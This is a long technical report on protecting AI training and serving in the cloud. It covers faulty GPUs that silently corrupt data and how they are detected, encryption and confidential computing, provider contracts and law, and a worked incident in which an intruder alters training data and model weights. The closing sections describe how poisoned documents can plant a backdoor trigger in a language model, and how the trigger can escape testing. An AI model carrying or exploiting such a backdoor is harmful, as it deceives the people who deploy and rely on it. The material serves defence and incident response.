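Meta puts the rate of silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices and links it to the dense silicon in accelerators such as GPUs. But Dixit and colleagues trace the figure to a study Meta published in 2021, which found hundreds of defective CPUs among hundreds of thousands of machines. Because both counts are round numbers, the figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it applies only to CPUs.

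*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitoring ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours, or about 4,000 GPU-years, identified 13 faulty GPUs. This is a rate of roughly three per thousand GPUs per year. The GPUs had all passed stress tests before they entered the cluster, so the rate would be higher if it included GPUs that failed the tests.

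Zheng and colleagues cite Meta's figures from training its Llama 3 models, which show one hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, with silent data corruption causing 1.4% of the failures. That is about one such failure every eight days, or just under three per thousand GPUs per year, although several could come from the same device.

Meta's figure therefore has the right order of magnitude, but it is probably low for GPUs that train models all year. At a rate of three per thousand per year, a developer who trained on 2,000 GPUs for two months should expect about one faulty GPU, so the one in the running example is not unusual.

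### Twenty-three defective GPUs

Zheng and colleagues analysed 23 GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters with confirmed silent data corruption. Ten had failed offline tests built from real training workloads. The other 13 had disrupted training jobs, and their errors looked like software bugs.

In one case, a GPU made a mistake while sorting tokens into groups for different parts of the model. The program crashed several lines later, in correct code, because two blocks of numbers no longer had matching sizes. In another case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in six of the runs, at a different step each time. A software bug would usually cause spikes at the same step, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

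Pre-deployment testing caught 25% of the confirmed faulty GPUs. Another 25% surfaced within two months of deployment, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, its error rate usually rose. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

The standard monitoring data did not distinguish the defective GPUs from healthy ones. Memory-error counts were unrelated to the corruption, and clock speeds, temperatures and status registers all looked normal. Dixit and colleagues observed that heat can provoke errors in a chip that is already defective, but a temperature reading doesn't show which chips are defective. A provider that collects only the hardware counters used to recognise training jobs would have no warning of the corruption.

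The two ByteDance studies disagree about whether memory can be a source of errors. Zheng and colleagues rule it out because ECC protects it, but Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose memory flipped one bit of a number between the forward and backward passes, and ECC did not report it.

### Why standard tests miss most of them

Zheng and colleagues ran existing detection methods on defective GPUs from production. The three offline methods, which test a GPU outside its normal work, found between 20% and 37.5% of them.

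| Method | Defective GPUs found |
|---|---|
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose faults | 37.5% |
| Watching the loss and the size of the gradients | 25% |
| Checking training statistics against calculated limits | 50% |
| Hardware Sentinel, applied to GPUs | 17.5% |

Stress tests typically repeat large matrix multiplications, but only about 17% of the 23 GPUs first showed their fault in that operation. Faults can also depend on the number format. Zheng and colleagues examined four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication, and all four gave correct results in the two 16-bit formats tested, so a test in either format would have missed the faults. One GPU made mistakes only when the input numbers fell within certain ranges.

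*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) reports the same dependence on the workload in 12 faulty servers from a cloud provider. One server trained a small model without error but made mistakes when the model's layers were twice as wide. Another failed only on the widest model tested.

The provider tests its servers with matrix multiplications, communication between chips and a short training run, and compares the results with known correct ones. Pei and colleagues assume that a server that passes all these tests will not silently corrupt data on any workload. ByteDance's results make that assumption doubtful. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics for hours on eight machines known to be faulty, and the diagnostics identified two.

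Some faults also cause errors extremely rarely. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workload that had raised the alarm on each GPU and found that the share of wrong results ranged from 100% down to 10^−6%, or one in 100 million. If a GPU errs in a fraction p of runs, a test needs about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of detecting an error. That means 300 runs for a 1% error rate and 300 million for the lowest rate they measured, so no fixed-length test can rule out every fault.

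Restarting a faulty GPU can hide the fault. Lei and colleagues rebooted a GPU with a memory fault, and it passed every offline test, but the corruption came back a month later. A provider that reboots a suspect machine, retests it and returns it to service could therefore expose its next customer to the same fault.

### Why the loss curve is a weak alarm

Computation errors can be hard to see in the training loss, which developers already monitor. Zheng and colleagues tested this by randomly changing 10% of the values in a model's calculations during training, by 1% in one run and by 10% in another, and comparing the loss with that of an unmodified run. Early in training, the loss differed by less than 0.1 in absolute terms and less than 5% in relative terms, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. A single faulty GPU among thousands would often disturb far fewer values.

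Part of the reason is that training tolerates errors. Many operations rescale their inputs, which shrinks outliers, and later steps with correct arithmetic partly undo the damage. The loss also varies for reasons other than faulty hardware. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same training on fewer GPUs, the loss shifted more than it did with a faulty GPU.

Monitoring the loss detected 16% of injected faults, after an average delay of 127 steps. Similarly, only three of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues detected in production caused a visible failure.

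A normal loss curve might mean that the errors were harmless, and Pei and colleagues found some support for this. Under stable training settings, the final loss on the worst of their faulty servers was only 0.17% higher than on a healthy one. When they raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to ten times the default, five servers did noticeably worse and training on one diverged. Developers therefore can't assume the errors are harmless, because the outcome depends on how stable the run is.

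In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of two small language models during training and found that the loss is especially misleading for some faults. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to, barely moved the loss at the time but left the largest gap at the end. Errors elsewhere in the forward pass caused bigger jumps that faded. An alarm based on sudden jumps would therefore catch the less harmful faults first.

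A loss spike is still worth investigating. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes occasional spikes that engineers traced to one faulty GPU. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) propose a more direct method, a detector that looks for potentially harmful weight updates. When it finds one, the training job repeats the latest step. This worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Repeating the step suits a GPU that errs occasionally, but a GPU that errs every time could make the same mistake again. In both cases, the defective GPU stays in the job.

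### Replaying the training run

SDCHunter, ByteDance's system for finding faulty chips, repeats the suspicious calculation on different GPUs and compares the results bit for bit. It uses the real model, checkpoint and data because those exposed the fault.

Healthy GPUs can produce different bits for the same calculation. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10^20 + 1) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 gives 1. Thousands of GPUs that add up gradients in a varying order will get slightly different totals.

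ByteDance therefore makes training deterministic. The software reuses the same random numbers, fixes which version of each mathematical routine the GPUs run, and fixes the order in which they combine results even if the network changes. These settings have to be on during normal training, or the replay would repeat a different calculation. Zheng and colleagues measured a change of less than 0.01% in the time per step, and debugging took 70% less time.

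The next question is how many results to compare. More checks locate the fault more precisely but slow the job.

| Where the software computes hashes | Added running time | What a mismatch can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Communication between GPUs | 4.3% | The GPU |
| Each layer | 36.6% | The GPU and, roughly, the operation |
| Each individual operation | 683.9% | The GPU, the operation and the wrong block of numbers |

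Checking every operation makes training take almost eight times as long. Heavy monitoring can also hide faults. When Zheng and colleagues added it to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing inside the chips. SDCHunter therefore starts with fast checks across the whole job and runs the slower ones only on a small group of GPUs.

Large training jobs divide their GPUs into groups, each with a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. After a loss spike or an unexplained crash, SDCHunter reloads a recent checkpoint, splits the groups in half and gives both halves the same data, so each group has a counterpart in the other half that should produce identical results. Inside a group, the model's layers are spread over several GPUs in stages, and SDCHunter hashes the numbers that pass from one stage to the next.

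Suppose a job has eight groups, and group 3 is paired with group 7. If their hashes differ, one of the groups is faulty, and SDCHunter repeats the work on spare machines to find out which. The group whose result differs from the other two is the suspect. The developer removes it and resumes training from the last verified checkpoint. This stage replays fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes within an hour.

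SDCHunter does the detailed search away from the main job. It replays the bad step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, hashing every intermediate result. The first mismatch shows which operation went wrong and on which GPU. Engineers then confirm the fault with hardware tools or, if the GPU passes those, by replaying the recorded work many times. This also takes less than an hour, compared with several days before ByteDance had the system.

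SDCHunter had handled 40 incidents by the time the study was submitted. In tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, it added 1.1% to 3.9% to the running time. Zheng and colleagues also report that it found 100% of the defective production GPUs in their comparison. However, every percentage in the comparison corresponds to a whole number of GPUs out of 40, so the test set was probably the 40 GPUs that SDCHunter itself had found. Its 91% score on deliberately injected faults is a better guide to how well it detects defects.

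The bigger gap is that SDCHunter's replay starts only after an alarm, so it misses GPUs that corrupt the weights without causing a crash or a strange loss. Lei and colleagues counted 15 such cases among 18 incidents. A very rare fault may also fail to recur within 100 steps, so Zheng and colleagues advise keeping the recorded work and replaying it repeatedly. The hashes would match if every copy of the calculation went wrong in the same way, but this is unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently. Zheng and colleagues would like to hash results continuously, but they still need to reduce the overhead.

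### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of the computation in training a language model is matrix multiplication, which has a cheap mathematical check. If C = A × B, then

C × 1 = A × (B × 1)

where 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. Multiplying A by the row totals of B, which are 11 and 15, also gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty GPU returned 54 instead of 50, the second row of C would add up to 97 instead of 93, which would reveal the error.

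A second total can locate the mistake. *V-ABFT (2026)* describes multiplying each entry by its column number before adding. The wrong entry raises the plain total by 4 and the weighted total by 8. Since 8 divided by 4 is 2, the error is in column 2, and the software can subtract 4 from that entry to correct it.

Multiplying two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns, takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the row check takes about 50 million operations, less than 0.1% as many. Real implementations have higher overhead because they also have to move data. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product (2026)* cites a GPU version with an average overhead of 8.89%.

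Two errors in the same row can cancel when the row is summed, for instance if one entry is 4 too high and another 4 too low. Freivalds' test guards against this by multiplying by a vector of random numbers instead of a vector of ones. If the random numbers are zeros and ones, a wrong product passes at most half the time in exact arithmetic, so 20 independent repetitions reduce the chance of missing it to at most about one in a million.

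### Rounding hides small errors

GPUs round their results, so the two sides of the check rarely agree exactly, and the software has to ignore differences below some threshold. The standard formula for the threshold is valid only if the matrix size multiplied by the format's rounding unit is at most 0.01. For a size of 4,096, this product is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic, but about 32 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, so the formula doesn't apply in bfloat16.

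Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, set a threshold by measurement instead. He ran 20,000 correct bfloat16 multiplications on one GPU, recorded the differences, and estimated a threshold that would cause one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped bits in the results. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent (the part of a number that sets its size), or 76%, below the 90% target he had fixed in advance. It caught none of the 600 samples with flips in the lowest digits, which change a number by 0.4% to 3%. In a row of 4,096 numbers, changes that small can't be distinguished from rounding errors.

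Khosla measured these rates on bit flips he introduced himself, and real faults may look different. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption (2026)* simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and found that some flipped several bits at once. Khosla also cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which the check failed to flag corruption on 14 of 15 servers with real hardware faults, even in 32-bit arithmetic.

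Lei and colleagues built a system, AEGIS, that reduces the rounding problem. When a GPU multiplies bfloat16 matrices, it adds up the products in 32-bit precision and rounds to 16 bits only at the end. AEGIS computes its check from the 32-bit totals before they are rounded. In tests with injected errors, a check on the 16-bit results reached a similar detection rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. In production, none of the confirmed detections came from 16-bit checks.

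When a multiplication looks suspicious, AEGIS saves the row with the largest discrepancy, recalculates it when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports a fault only if the bits differ. A similar check covers part of attention. Each row of the attention weights P adds up to 1, and the backward pass computes dV = Pᵀ × dO, so the column totals of dV and dO must be equal. If they differ, there was an error in the calculation, possibly in an earlier step that produced P.

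AEGIS also checks calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results in the forward pass and recomputes them in the backward pass. With deterministic software, both versions should have identical bits, so AEGIS compares short fingerprints of them. This comparison caught 12 of the 18 incidents, and the mathematical checks and related warnings caught the other six. Neither method found every fault in the eight machines that Lei and colleagues studied closely, but together they did. Because both versions come from the same GPU, the comparison would miss a fault that gives the same wrong answer twice.

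Running both methods in full, with the row check, slowed training by about 1.6% on average. ByteDance reduced the slowdown in production to 0.86% by checking only a sample of the multiplications, so some errors go unchecked. Lei and colleagues searched for missed faults by replaying whole tasks and investigating unexplained crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover, and they say they can't rule out other missed faults.

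### Wrong answers during inference

ByteDance's figures come from training, and there is less public evidence about faulty chips that serve finished models. An error during inference does no lasting damage to the weights, because the service only reads them, but the defective chip keeps processing requests. Meta warns that one persistent fault can affect thousands of users, and that corrupted results can bypass policies meant to protect privacy or integrity.

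Several of the methods above don't work for inference. An inference service has no loss curve to monitor, and rechecking the hash of the weights in GPU memory doesn't detect arithmetic errors, because they leave the weights unchanged. A provider could send the same request to two GPUs and compare the answers, but rounding can differ depending on which other requests each GPU is processing at the same time, so the comparison would need deterministic inference software to be reliable.

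Meta describes a statistical alternative that records each neuron's normal output range and flags departures from it. The method adds considerable overhead, so Meta suggests applying it to a sample of requests. It makes large deviations easier to detect, but small ones still take extensive debugging.

Mathematical checks may work better in inference than in training. Many services quantise their models to 8-bit integers, and checks in integer arithmetic involve no rounding, so any mismatch is a real error. Khosla describes work by Xie and colleagues (2025), who set thresholds that allow accuracy to fall by up to 0.5%, so that the service recalculates only when the damage is likely to be noticeable. Integer circuits may not be safer, though, because two of the four GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested in several number formats also got 8-bit integer multiplications wrong.

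## What the provider may inspect and who acts on an alert

A provider can test its own chips without anyone's permission. Checking a customer's documents or weights is harder because encryption may make them unreadable, and contracts and laws limit what the provider may do with files it can read.

### Who holds the key

Encryption turns a file into ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the key. AWS has encrypted new S3 objects by default since January 2023, and Google Cloud encrypts all stored customer content (Lu, 2025, *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology). By default, the provider creates and keeps the key. This protects a file if somebody steals the disk, but not against an intruder with an engineer's password, because the storage service decrypts files for any account with permission to read them. The provider can also technically run every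 check on a file's contents, and only its own rules and promises stop it from doing so without permission.

A customer-managed key usually stays in the provider's key-management service, but the customer decides which accounts and services may use it. A data-quality service or malware scanner therefore works only while the customer lets it use the key. The customer can withdraw everyone's permission at once, which locks out an intruder but also stops the monitoring. Customers can also keep the key entirely to themselves, and Lu writes that Microsoft then has access to neither the key nor the data.

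Customers can also encrypt files before uploading them. The provider can still hash the ciphertext, answer sampling audits and analyse access logs, since none of these needs the key. It can't look for duplicates, odd documents or malicious code, so the customer has to do that on a machine that has the key.

Modern encryption software usually adds an authentication tag, a short value that only a key holder can compute. Decryption fails if anyone else has changed the file. An attacker can still restore an older encrypted file, whose tag remains valid, so the customer needs a separate record of the latest version. Encrypting an unchanged file again normally produces different ciphertext, so a monitor that compares ciphertext hashes will raise a false alarm whenever the customer re-encrypts a file with a new key.

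Encrypting the weights before upload protects them only until the developer's software decrypts them, which it has to do before a GPU can run the model. On an ordinary rented machine, the provider's control software could then read or change the weights in memory.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing closes this gap by encrypting memory while it is in use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent hardware. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the provider's host software cannot read or alter. The hardware detects attempts to corrupt that memory or replay old contents. The GPUs start in a matching protected state, and the hardware encrypts their links to the processor and to each other.

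The customer verifies the set-up through attestation. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The GPU also supplies a signed report. The customer compares these reports with the expected values for the software it approved. If they match, the customer can release the key that decrypts the weights. If the approved software also contains the weights' hash, it can refuse to load the intruder's replacement weights.

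*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a publicly verifiable policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). Without seeing any weights, a user could detect that an intruder had swapped the model, unless the intruder had also changed the policy.

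Attestation covers the software that the machine loaded at launch, but approved software can still train on poisoned data. If a faulty GPU multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the hardware will protect the incorrect result from tampering. Confidential virtual machines also deprive the provider of some of its own monitoring. For example, a tool like Meta's Hardware Sentinel couldn't read software errors inside one unless the customer shared them.

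Large training runs are still hard to verify. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged the technology better suited to checking single GPUs than whole frontier training runs, because it did not yet support several GPUs at once. The Blackwell study, from August, describes protected systems with several GPUs, so that reason is out of date. But verifying thousands of GPUs across many servers is a much bigger job than protecting the links between a few.

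For GPUs without these features, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes using a protected processor to check a kind of training that limits what a model reveals about individual records. The processor holds the model and the random numbers, sends the heavy arithmetic to an unprotected GPU and recomputes a random sample of the results. If it rechecked 1% of the steps, it would have a 63% chance of catching a GPU that got 100 steps wrong and a 99% chance of catching one that got 500 wrong. A check like this could catch a faulty GPU as well as a dishonest provider, but would almost certainly miss an error in a single step.

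| Arrangement | Provider alone | Provider, if the customer allows it | Customer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | Stored-file checksums, access logs, chip tests | Data statistics, model scans | None |
| Customer-managed key in the provider's key service | Access logs, chip tests | Hashes of the original files, data statistics, model scans | None |
| Encryption before upload | Hashes of ciphertext, access logs, chip tests | None | Signatures on the original files, data statistics, model scans |
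| Confidential computing | Access logs, service health, chip tests between jobs | Results that the customer's software reports | Attestation, rechecks of weights in memory |

### Duties in contracts and audits

Lu finds that AWS, Microsoft and Google divide security duties in broadly the same way. The provider secures the infrastructure, and the customer secures its own applications and data. Google calls its version "shared fate" because it puts more emphasis on secure default settings.

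By this division, the overwritten weights are mainly the customer's responsibility, because the storage service correctly carried out a request from an authorised account. The poisoned delivery is also mainly the customer's responsibility. The faulty GPU is the provider's responsibility, but the damage is in the customer's checkpoint, which the provider has promised not to inspect.

Provider contracts differ in how clearly they limit access to customer data. Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. That wording might cover some integrity checks on file contents, so a customer who wants such checks, or wants to forbid them, should get a more specific clause.

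The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (June 2026) divide responsibilities in more detail. The alliance is an industry association, and its guidelines are voluntary unless a contract or regulator adopts them. Under the guidelines, auditors should look for documents stating that the provider has custody of the data and the customer keeps ownership, and check that the provider has assigned every control to itself, a supplier or the customer.

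The control on integrity checks calls for comparing cryptographic hashes of model checkpoints at least once a year, depending on risk, and after any change of hands. A yearly check could leave the intruder's weights in service for months. A much stricter control requires somebody to verify a model's signature every time it is loaded from storage, which would stop the replacement weights at the server's next restart. The provider is responsible for monitoring stored files and supporting customers who sign their models.

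Two of the other controls are poorly suited to providers. Under the control on data poisoning, auditors should verify that providers validate the sources of training data and filter out suspicious records. But a provider can't do this if customers encrypt their data before upload, and needs their permission if they don't. The control on model scanning calls for a scan at every handover, but its checklist for providers covers only access, logging, transfer and backup, so an auditor could complete it without finding out whether anyone scans the models.

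### What the law requires

The Cloud Security Alliance lists three laws that may require a provider to contact authorities: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and NIS2 directive, and the US law CIRCIA. The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers. None of these laws explicitly requires a cloud provider to hash its customers' model weights, but altered data can trigger a duty to notify.

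| Law | Who has to act | Trigger | Who receives the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The company that decides how to use the personal data; its cloud provider has to tell that company | A security breach, including one that alters personal data | The regulator within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely; affected people if the risk is high |
| NIS2 | Cloud providers, data-centre operators and other listed organisations | A significant incident, which can involve the integrity of data | A national authority or response team, with a first warning within 24 hours |
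| CIRCIA | Critical-infrastructure operators, under rules that the law directs CISA to write | A substantial cyber incident | CISA, within 72 hours |
| AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The AI Act also requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to take measures against data poisoning where appropriate, with start dates that depend on the type of system. The supplier may not be the company that rents out the servers.

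These laws might not require anyone to report the swapped weights. The intruder used a customer's password, so the provider may have had no breach of its own to report, and a weights file is not clearly personal data. The GDPR would be much more likely to require a notice for an altered training file that contained people's names.

Lu describes a 2024 draft US rule that would have required compute providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potentially dangerous capabilities. It would not have required anyone to check whether a third party had tampered with those models. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in 2025.

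### Should providers guard their customers' AI?

Heim and colleagues argue that the law should require providers to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and help enforce rules. One provider hosts many AI companies, so improving its security protects them all, to a standard many couldn't reach alone. Preventing attacks also benefits the public, so governments could require protection, as they already do for data centres that handle health records.

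They judge that current measures, combined with good customer practice, stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. They suggest stricter standards for providers whose hardware can train frontier models, and they want oversight of the providers too, including spot checks and possibly licences.

Their main examples are stolen models and attacks that shut down services. The argument extends easily to preventing tampering, because the same defences keep out thieves and saboteurs. It is weaker for monitoring, because a provider can protect the weights from intruders without examining them, but has to examine a newly trained model to tell whether it has a backdoor.

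Lu examines the constitutional problems that arise if the US government compels providers to monitor customers. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable government searches, and it covers a private company's search only if the company acts as the government's agent. That depends partly on whether the company had its own reasons to search, and a provider that opened encrypted training data only because a law required it would struggle to show that it did. Customers who encrypt their data also have a good claim to privacy. Records of compute use and payments get much less protection, because the provider already keeps them for ordinary business.

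The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, but courts often allow laws that require companies to disclose plain facts. Lu thinks a duty to judge whether a model could be malicious would be harder to defend. She also thinks that forcing a provider to write a decryption tool would probably be unconstitutional, because encryption software expresses the provider's public commitment to privacy.

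Supporters of monitoring can respond by citing *United States v. Bebris*, in which Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose was enough to show that it wasn't a government agent when it scanned for images of child abuse. A cloud provider could also claim a business purpose in scanning for tampering, since customers would leave a service that let intruders sabotage their models. Supporters can also cite the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who has argued that encryption can't create a constitutional expectation of privacy, and other commentators who regard encryption as purely functional code that free-speech law doesn't cover.

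Lu answers that the Supreme Court has since given more weight to how people use technology, particularly in cases about mobile phones. The question of compelled decryption remains open. In 2016, Apple fought an order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got in by other means before the courts fully resolved the dispute. Lu prefers to limit reports to objective measurements, but acknowledges that regulators would then learn less about the actual risk.

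Most integrity monitoring avoids this dispute because the customer orders the checks and receives the results. Even a compulsory notice that a file's hash changed on a certain date would state a plain fact. But a law requiring providers to search training data for poison would face all of Lu's objections, since calling a document poisoned is often a matter of judgement.

Hashes are not completely private either. A provider with the hashes of known files can recognise those files in a customer's storage, which is how companies find known images of child abuse. A customer can prevent this by using a keyed hash, which mixes a secret into the calculation.

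Another argument against forced decryption is that it puts integrity at risk. Large files are normally protected with symmetric encryption, in which the key that opens a file can also create a valid replacement. Anyone who stole a government's access key could tamper with the data as well as read it.

### Evidence the provider can't rewrite

The provider itself may be the source of tampering. A rogue administrator, or an outsider who breaks into the control plane (the software that creates machines and manages storage), could alter a file directly on the storage hardware, so the change never appears in the customer's logs. Either could also make the storage service return a false checksum.

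Banerjee and Aarne count insiders among the main threats to AI integrity and recommend tamper-proof logs. AWS limits staff who maintain its confidential-computing machines to a small set of commands that can't access customer data, according to Lu. The Cloud Security Alliance leaves the question of staff access to separate audit reports such as SOC 2, in which an outside auditor reviews a company's controls. These reports cover a past period, so they can't rule out a recent change to a particular model.

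The customer can collect some evidence of its own by keeping the signed manifest elsewhere, occasionally downloading the weights, and hashing them on its own machine. At one gigabit per second, the 140 GB file takes about 19 minutes to download. A dishonest provider could let the customer download a clean copy while loading an altered one onto the server, so the customer should also hash the bytes as they load into a confidential virtual machine.

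Copying logs to another provider as they arrive prevents anyone from editing them later, though a compromised cloud provider could still leave out entries from the start. For attestation, the customer should check the signatures against the chip maker's certificates itself, because a verification service run by the cloud provider could return false results. Attestation is also vulnerable to people with physical access to the server, such as data-centre insiders. In 2025, academic researchers used inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to recover an Intel attestation key, which let them forge reports.

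Customers who rent GPUs without attestation can check which chip they are using. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measure how long each block of processing cores takes to reach different regions of the GPU's memory. The pattern is a stable fingerprint of the physical chip. Their software combines it with other measurements in a small certificate that also supports claims about the chip's model and rough location. A developer could use the fingerprint to recognize a faulty GPU if the provider assigned it to them again. The certificate does not show whether the chip's calculations are correct.

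### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the intruder also edited the training data. The developer stores its 100 million documents in 10,000 files and hashes the files every 90 days. On day 90, the check flags one file whose hash no longer matches the signed manifest. According to the access log, the engineer's account overwrote the file on day 20. A 60-day training run started on day 25, and the resulting model is now in service.

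The job runs in the developer's account, so the developer receives the result and the provider may never learn of it. The developer's staff first hash the file again and look for an approved change, such as the deletion of a person's data at their request, but find none.

To preserve the evidence, staff copy the altered file, its earlier version and the log entries into a locked bucket in an account that the stolen credentials can't reach. Before shutting down any machine the intruder used, they save its memory. They need to act quickly because logs expire and automatic rules may delete old versions. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to check whether mismatched clocks could affect a reconstruction of events. If two systems' clocks differ by an hour, a training job may appear to have read the file before the edit when it actually read it afterwards.

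Staff then quarantine everything the intruder could have affected. They revoke the engineer's credentials, end any open sessions, and block access to the altered file without deleting it. In the registry, they mark every model trained since the last successful hash check on day 0 as unapproved. Starting from day 20 would be risky because the intruder may have tampered with the logs. They also search for everything else the account touched and find the overwritten weights.

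Restoring the file is simple if versioning was on. Staff copy back the version from before day 20, verify it against the manifest and make training jobs request that exact version. Restoring from a backup is less certain unless staff have practised it, so the alliance's auditors look for successful recovery tests at least once a year.

**Tracing the affected models.** Data lineage is the record that links each version of a dataset to the training runs that read it and the models they produced. If the developer logged reads, the storage log lists every job that fetched the altered file, in this case the 60-day run and a smaller fine-tuning job. Staff then look for anything derived from the resulting models, including quantised copies, adapters and other models trained on their answers.

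To support this search, a registry entry needs the dataset's version number or hash as well as its path. The provider can record much of this lineage from metadata alone, and the alliance wants providers to track data from its arrival through storage and processing.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint rarely helps. Training software normally shuffles its data, so if the intruder altered 250 documents, the run would read the first of them after about 1/251 of its length on average. In a 60-day run, that is less than six hours after the start, so the only clean checkpoints would preserve almost no work.

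The developer has to notify the companies that use the affected models. It should also tell the provider, which may have logs of the intruder's other activity. If the file contained personal data, the GDPR gives the developer 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to report it, so staff can't wait for a complete investigation. If the intruder had come in through the provider's systems, the provider would have to notify the developer. The alliance's auditors check that such notices name the affected services, machines and regions. A developer tracing altered data also needs file names, versions and times, and should ask for these in the contract.

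**Deciding whether to retrain.** Unlike a developer whose data was poisoned before delivery, this developer has a clean earlier version, so staff can compare the two versions and read exactly the documents that changed. If the changes are random garbage in a few hundred documents, the model is probably unharmed and can return to service after ordinary tests. If the documents share an unusual phrase followed by malicious instructions, staff can prompt the model with that phrase and see how it responds.

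If the model responds to the trigger, the developer has to take it out of service and can use the previous model while retraining. A model that doesn't respond may still have a backdoor, because the real trigger may be a variation that nobody tried. Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, and repeating the run on 2,000 GPUs for 60 days would take 2.9 million GPU-hours, or about $5.8 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A developer might accept the remaining risk for a model that suggests recipes, but it should retrain one that writes software for banks. Before restarting, it should verify all 10,000 files against the manifest. The same check on day 25 would have caught the altered file before the first run began.
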